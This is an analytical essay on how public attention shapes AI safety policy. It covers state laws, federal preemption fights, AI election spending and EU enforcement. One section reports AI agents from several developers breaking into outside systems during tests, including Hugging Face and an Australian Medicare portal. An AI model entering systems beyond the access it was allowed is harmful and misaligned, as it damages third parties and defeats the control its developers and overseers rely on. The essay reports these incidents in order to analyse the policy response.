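Everyone noticed COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded most of it. A 2022 law created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy, which the Trump administration left almost unstaffed in 2025. By autumn 2021, legislators in at least 26 states had restricted the powers of public health officials, mostly in reaction to closures and mask rules. This backlash resembles Downs's third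 stage, except that the public had directly experienced the burdens of the response.

Voters may also give politicians the wrong incentives. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

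### Repeal and quiet erosion

A rule can erode without being repealed. It stays in the law but does less, usually because of smaller budgets, unfilled jobs, missed deadlines or a decision not to prosecute. Erosion can happen without anybody choosing it. If an inspection agency's budget stays at $100 million while prices rise by 3% a year, after ten years the money buys only what $74 million bought at the start. If the number of products the agency has to inspect also doubles in that time, it can spend only about 37% as much on each one, after inflation.

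Voters' inattention makes eroding a policy more attractive to politicians than repealing it, partly because, on Arnold's account, voters find erosion harder to trace. Another reason is that, in Matějka and Tabellini's formula, attention rises above its minimum only when the stakes are large. With the numbers used earlier for the safety rule, someone who would lose $5,000 from repeal has an attention level of 0.8 and notices $4,000 of the loss. If politicians take away the same $5,000 in ten steps of $500, the person's attention stays at the minimum of 0.1 each time. They then notice only $500 in all, so an eighth as much of the loss counts against the politicians.

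Eroding a policy also requires less agreement than repealing it. In the United States, repeal usually needs the House, 60 senators and the president, while an agency head can leave jobs unfilled without anyone else's approval. Courts can order an agency to request funding, as they did with the consumer bureau, but they can hardly make it investigate diligently.

### How inattention can protect a rule

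The same obstacles protect a rule from repeal. Its opponents must persuade busy legislators to spend time on a subject that few voters care about, and they may decide that a favourable exemption is easier to get. Patashnik and Zelizer report a finding that a federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate about 90% would last the decade, though the risk is higher when a Congress with a different party balance inherits the programme. A severely underfunded programme still counts as surviving in these figures, so they are better evidence about repeal than about erosion.

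More attention might have shortened the life of some policies. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents claimed, falsely, that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins.

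Inattention protects a rule only if the rule continues by default. New START did not, and neither did parts of America's main pandemic preparedness law, which expired in September 2023 because Congress had not renewed them.

### Comparing the cases

| Policy | Attention at adoption | Attention later | Organised defenders | Measurable results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | High in the US, lower in much of Europe | Low | Scientists, officials, makers of substitutes | Yes: gases in the air | In force and extended |
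| Nuclear power safety | High in the 1970s | Lower, with peaks after accidents | Local opponents and environmental groups | Partly: radiation doses, but meltdowns are rare | Strict for decades, now loosening in the US |
| Arms control | High for the 1963 test ban, low for inspections | Mostly low, except in the early 1980s | Governments that fear other countries' weapons | Mostly: explosions, warheads, nuclear material | Test ban and inspections remain; New START expired |
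| Monetary policy | Low for central bank independence | Low until inflation nears 4% | Bond investors and banks | Yes: monthly inflation | Fed independence survived a 5–4 ruling |
| Finance | High after the 2008 crash | Low, with a brief revival in 2023 | Retailers on card fees; unions and states on the consumer bureau | Partly: banks' capital, but crashes are rare | Much of the law remains; supervision and enforcement weaker |

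The policies that lasted cannot be told apart from those that weakened by how much attention they got at adoption. Clear measurements and defenders with their own stake in the policy seem to matter more, which is not encouraging for AI. But the five cases differ in too many ways to show which feature was responsible, and several of the entries are matters of judgement.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People study the Montreal Protocol and independent central banks because they worked, and the political scientist Andrea Campbell, whom Patashnik and Zelizer quote, makes the same complaint about research on how policies build their own support. Suppose governments had adopted 100 technical rules, 80 of them with measurable results, and only ten had lasted, eight from the 80 and two from the other 20. Both groups would have a 10% survival rate, so measurement would have made no difference.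 But someone who studied only the ten survivors might conclude that measurement explained why they lasted, since eight of them had measurable results. Avoiding that mistake requires a list of the 90 failures, and most of them are probably too obscure for anyone to have compiled one.

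## What has happened to AI safety rules so far?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union could inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their developers. The US Congress had passed nothing comparable, but it had stopped a plan to suspend state AI laws because people with very different goals all disliked it. Large companies could usually accept the rules that governments agreed to enact, which fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics better than rival theories. The main exceptions are recorded votes that opponents could later use against a politician.

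### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan for catastrophic risks, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Elon Musk and several prominent AI scientists supported it. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

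Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. The cost to companies probably mattered more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and similar bills in other states left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as developers' liability. SB 53 also had the backing of the governor's own experts. Newsom had convened a working group after the veto, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as applying the group's recommendations.

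According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that must write a framework.

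Companies weakened the bill before it became law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The bill lost its requirement for independent audits. Late changes also narrowed the protection for employees who report dangers, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) details. The protection now mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not qualify.

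Most of the big developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 largely requires them to keep publishing the frameworks and to follow them. This roughly fits the theory of quiet politics, which predicts that a rule passes when large companies accept its content. But OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed it. Wiener also fits James Q. Wilson's description of a political entrepreneur, since herebounded from the failure of his first bill with a second, and without him there might have been no law for the companies to soften.

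### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 119 votes to 22 in one chamber and 58 to 1 in the other. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain serious risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

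| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars the release of models that are too dangerous | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

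New York kept some features of its own, including stronger oversight with a new office inside the state's financial regulator, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences from California's law minor but meaningful, and think the convergence matters more.

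In both states, legislators voted for a strict bill by large margins, and then the governor insisted on a milder version. Arnold's account of latent opinion explains the legislators' votes well, since voters could trace a disaster to a recorded vote against AI safety. They could hardly trace one to an amendment a governor negotiated in private, so companies had more influence at that stage. The evidence also cannot rule out that the governors sincerely thought the original bills were too strict.

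Illinois has since passed a law of the same type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. *Regulating the Frontier* calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point", although the institute is usually wary of regulation.

Courts may have more influence than legislatures on whether these laws last. The US Constitution limits how far one state can burden trade with the others, and California's SB 53 applies to developers wherever they work. New York's RAISE Act may have a better chance in court because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

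### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version pressured states to accept the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

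The moratorium's opponents had little in common. They included 40 attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, children's safety groups, and musicians who wanted to stop AI from imitating their voices. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, was mostly worried about children and her state's music industry. Very few of these people were campaigning about AI catastrophes. Laws against catastrophic risk survived partly because the moratorium would have blocked them along with laws that far more people cared about.

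The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Two days before the vote, Blackburn agreed to a shorter, five-year moratorium with some exceptions, but she later withdrew her support. Once the proposal was certain to lose, its backers had no reason to defend it on the record, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The true split may have been closer to even.

Two theories explain the result about equally well. Senators may have feared that voters would blame them if a chatbot later harmed a child in a state whose law they had suspended. Or they may have been swayed by organised opposition from governors and attorneys general, who would have lost powers they already had. Every state law gives some officials a similar reason to resist preemption, whether or not their voters are interested in AI.

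The moratorium's supporters tried again by seeking to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed in late 2025. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can put pressure on states not to pass one. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia publicly criticised the pressure and still won his race for the state senate in June 2026, even though Utah is a Republican state.

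SB 53 has also survived so far. It became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, yet by November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was discussing the choices California faces in implementing it.

### Many bills and no national law

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several were bipartisan, and most of the serious ones would limit states' power in exchange for national safety rules that companies would accept.

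In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the first large attempt of the year at federal AI rules. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes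 requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports.

Senators went further on safety. Their draft bill would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would not require the evaluators who test models to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) reports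 that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic has been among the large developers most willing to accept regulation, so the case is useful evidence about quiet politics. It suggests that even a company that wants rules will try to write them itself, though in this case publicity made it retreat on one point.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems that show signs of becoming so, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026) reports that Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

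| Proposal | Duties for developers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Suspends most for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year | Freezes laws on AI development for three years | Never enacted; the FRONTIER Act followed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Sets uniform national standards | Not enacted |
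| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government can block models | Overrides them | Not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | | Not enacted |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Government can block models through a court | Overrides some | Company is rewriting it |

It is much easier to assemble a majority against a bill than for one. Suppose that out of 100 legislators, 40 want mild national rules that override the states, 35 want strict national rules that let the states do more, and 25 want to leave AI to the states. If everyone votes only for their first choice, the mild bill loses 60 to 40 and the strict one loses 65 to 35, even though 75 legislators want a national law. A moratorium on state laws with no national rules would do even worse, because all 60 legislators who oppose overriding the states would reject it,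 as would some of the other 40.

The 40 and the 35 could still agree on strict rules that override the states, which is roughly the deal the Senate draft offers. But each side would have to prefer that deal to waiting. After November, many Democrats had good reason to wait, because they had just won control of the next Congress. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

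Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat against a candidate she had endorsed, CBS News reports in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. He told MIT Technology Review that he had hoped for decisive action by the end of the year but did not expect it, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He wants a strong federal regulator, compulsory audits and a way to shut models down, and he opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws. Pho (2026) writes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that the new majority appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, although a first-term member may have little say in how. President Trump could also veto whatever it passes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

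### What the election money bought

The AI industry tried to influence congressional elections as well as legislation. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national law. It began with about $100 million and planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

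The network's total funding is not entirely clear. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker run by Citation Needed counts $75.1 million raised by the network's four committees. Part of the difference may be money raised by an affiliated organisation that doesn't have to name its donors.

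A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic told the nonprofit not to spend the donation on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

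The two networks concentrated on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores complained the attack would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic then came to his defence. By the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

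Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centres. Bores was polling in single digits before the industry's attacks began, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin thinks a backlash against the attacks caused the rise. He has an interest in saying so, and $15 million of support would help most candidates, but the race is still poor evidence that the industry can punish its critics. Nor is it good evidence that safety money wins elections, since Bores lost even though his side outspent the other by nearly two to one.

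In November the industry also lost the competitive race it had spent the most on. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the whole campaign, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Republicans did badly overall that night, so AI may have had little to do with these losses. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres contributed to Democratic victories. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found no candidate who clearly won or lost because of AI alone.

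The content of the advertisements is more informative than who won. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' commercials largely avoided the subject of AI. In Texas, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A few smaller groups did run advertisements about candidates' positions on AI. But the networks' consultants, who had millions of dollars to spend, evidently thought other subjects would move more votes, which agrees with the polls in which few voters put AI first.

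The industry also became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future preferred safe seats. Donating to someone who is certain to win doesn't change who governs, but it might make that person more willing to talk to the donor. The network still had just over $20 million at the end. Unspent money can deter politicians too, and nobody outside a legislator's office will know if they decide not to sponsor a bill for fear of ending up like Bores.

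Mancur Olson's theory therefore explains what happens in legislative committees better than it explains elections. A few rich donors organised quickly, as he would have expected, but so did a few on the other side. Companies got amendments to SB 53 that were probably worth more to them than anything they won in the midterms.

### Europe's delay and its new powers

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run medical devices, were due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

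Supporters of the delay had a practical argument, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. But postponing a rule is also a familiar way to weaken it without repealing it. Thousands of companies that use or sell high-risk systems would have had to pay to comply, while most of the people who would benefit, such as rejected job applicants, didn't know the protection was coming.

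The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, from 2 December 2026. Legislators added the ban after a scandal early in the year over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They therefore delayed requirements that few people understood while quickly imposing a ban that anyone could understand. This supports the attention-weighted theory, although the ban was also much cheaper to comply with and had almost no respectable opponents.

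Rules for the most capable models fared better. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%", August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the penalty for violating SB 53.

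The powers took effect without a new vote because legislators had set the date in 2024, when AI was getting a great deal of attention. Companies could have lobbied to delay them too, and some may have tried. But only a few companies make such models, and most of them had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so delay was worth less to them than to the much larger group that uses high-risk systems. The Commission has not yet used the powers to fine anyone, so it is too early to call this part of the law a success.

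### After the break-ins

In mid-2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside computer systems while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration"). Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. The company explained in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

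SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law makes companies report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software platform is unlikely to do. Wiener called the gap a mistake. A month after the news, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. At the time, OpenAI’s president was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted Congress to override state laws. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted a say in changes it expected anyway.

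In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards").

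Latent opinion best explains Newsom's reversal, because opponents could have blamed a worse accident on his veto. The share of Americans who named AI as a leading problem barely rose after the break-in, so he was not responding to an existing outcry. He may also simply have been alarmed. An executive order is a fragile remedy in any case, because the next governor can withdraw it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

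A breach in Australia shows a weakness in fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). Other outsiders have little chance of raising the alarm if even the victim takes about three months to find out.

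The White House responded by changing its tone more than its policy. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations". So far the task force looks like the kind of visible action that Cameron and Gordon warn about. It could still be useful if it gives officials access to information that companies now keep private.

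The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these governments. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on the 4th. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover tests inside a laboratory because it exempts research, as The Next Web noted in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). If courts agree, neither California's law nor Europe's will have covered the most serious incidents since they passed, and legislators would have to extend both laws to unreleased models.

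## Would more public attention help or harm AI risk policy?

More public attention would probably make it easier to stop governments from weakening AI rules, but harder to write good new ones. Whether campaigners should want more attention depends mainly on how much damage a badly designed rule would do, and on whether companies would accept strict rules without public pressure. Experiments show a short message can make people want more regulation. But in the one experiment that followed up, the effect had disappeared within about two months, and none of the experiments measured votes.

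### The case for staying out of the spotlight

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues against seeking public attention. Once voters care about some aspect of AI, he says, policy on it starts to depend on whatever else is bothering them. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Politicians will fit AI into arguments they were already making, as Bernie Sanders did with his opposition to large corporations. Whether those politicians succeed will then depend more on the economy and the rest of the news than on how dangerous the models are.

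Leicht thinks this matters more for some policies than for others. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs could never pass without public pressure. Blocking a bill needs little precision, and the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws only had to agree that it disliked the idea. But he fears that crude rules for the most capable models could do more harm than good. They might lead companies to use such models only inside their own laboratories, where the public has less influence over them. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this worry more concrete. It happened during a company's own test, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented it.

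He therefore wants experts, companies and officials to settle the most demanding rules early and quietly. On issues that will become prominent anyway, he wants them to prepare ideas that politicians can adopt later. For example, they could persuade populists now that a higher corporate income tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI use, and better policy.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht adds that a mass movement would struggle to stay useful because the rules worth asking for change with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can count deaths, but AI campaigners can't observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Members might drift towards simpler causes,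 such as hostility to technology companies. Politicians might also dismiss real public concern as manufactured by wealthy donors. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists.

He describes seeking public attention as a gamble that makes policy more volatile. Suppose a quiet compromise would certainly cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A public campaign would have a one in five chance of cutting it by ten points, but would otherwise produce a clumsy law that raises it by one. The campaign is slightly better on average, cutting the risk by 1.2 points. If the clumsy law would raise the risk by two points instead, the campaign's average cut falls to 0.4 points and the compromise is better. But someone who thinks companies would almost certainly reject the compromise should choose the campaign in either case.

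### The case for public pressure

Advocates of mobilisation think companies would reject or dilute the compromise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) start from the premise of quiet politics, which is that elites decide the issues voters ignore. They expect those decisions to favour faster development over safety because the technology lobby is strong. "Without salience, policymakers will not act against entrenched interests", they write.

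Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, makes a similar argument in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). He argues that safety experts can't match the industry's money and influence, so they need allies with their own power. McCoy says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and if the safety community avoids ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to lead people to that issue by "side roads", through their worries about their children and about data centres.

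Recent AI laws suggest that more public attention would help. California's SB 53 lost its independent audits, and New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, in negotiations that few voters followed. The historical evidence is weaker. *Effective AI Outreach* claims that history supports campaigners because public concern drives government action and not the reverse. This is too simple, since governments set up nuclear inspections and independent central banks when few voters took any interest in them.

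The movement is still small. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a few dozen to a couple of hundred people. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns over AI remained "disparate and localized". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise found that striking Hollywood writers, opponents of a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence had little in common. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes that campaigners unite around a shared complaint about concentrated power and organise in unions, churches and town halls.

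A movement can also attract people who discredit it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned about this kind of association. Transformer argues instead that political organising gives angry people a better outlet.

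### Leicht's replies

Leicht accepts that campaigners have good reason to seek public attention if the industry refuses every compromise. He thinks companies should anticipate this and make a deal first, because an angry public would eventually impose something worse on them. He also denies that AI safety resembles the fight against tobacco, in which poor charities faced a rich industry, since safety groups now have money and access of their own.

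This reply concedes much to the other side, because companies will fear an angry public only if somebody might rouse it. The quiet deal therefore needs other people to be willing to campaign loudly. Leicht also hopes that the political spending groups on both sides will coordinate to keep delicate issues out of elections, but in 2026 they fought each other over the Manhattan primary.

One objection to Leicht's plan is that it deprives the public of a say, which he writes worries him too. He describes the plan as "buying some time to clean up our room before the sovereign comes" and argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge what they did.

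That reasonably describes how representative government usually works, and the public would not write the technical rules under any plan. But voters can judge a record only if they can see it, and it is hard to tell who is responsible for a technical compromise. The compromise could also remain in force after the term in which politicians made it, especially if it overrode state laws. Paying to keep candidates from discussing a subject goes further than letting representatives do their work, because it withholds information voters would need to judge them later.

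### Eleven thousand people and three speeches

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how political messages about AI affect people. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Few knew much about the technology. Only 24% of the comparison group correctly said that language models work by prediction, less than the one-third expected from random guessing among the three answers. Yet 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

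Most participants then read one of three statements about AI and automation by an invented politician, while the comparison group read nothing. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone could then choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements, or choose none. Those who chose a petition could follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it on Change.org.

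| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, and its abstract are broader than its results. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The balanced statement's effect came almost entirely from the pro-technology petition, where willingness to sign fell 3.4 points, and a campaigner for stricter rules would not mind that. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what such a campaigner would say, had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

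Other results support Leicht's point about precision. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education spending slightly and by similar amounts. The exception was a robot tax, which people who read the pessimistic statement liked more than people who read the optimistic one. Mostly, though, a warning made people want politicians to act but didn't give people a clearer idea of which policies they wanted.

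Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs from a fictional politician. A real campaign would repeat its message many times, so this result is better evidence about single messages than about movements.

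### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which dangers would move people to act. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was most compelling and which was least. Even people who like every message have to choose, which avoids the inflated scores people give when they rate messages one at a time.

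Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper suggests that extinction ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It did not test these explanations on AI.

The method ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people any of them would move, so the winner may only be the best of 18 weak messages. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be a better subject for getting people's attention than for getting them to write to a legislator.

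People might also respond more to warnings about extinction if they had more time to consider them or heard a better story. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the risk from AI, if development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates changed most among those who had known least about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they weren't typical of the public. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story tested was an invented one about a single identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which did better than real news stories about other harms. Engagious's focus groups responded similarly to the story of the Hugging Face break-in. People may object more to hearing about catastrophic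 risk in the abstract than to the subject itself.

### What kind of rules do people want?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between two hypothetical proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

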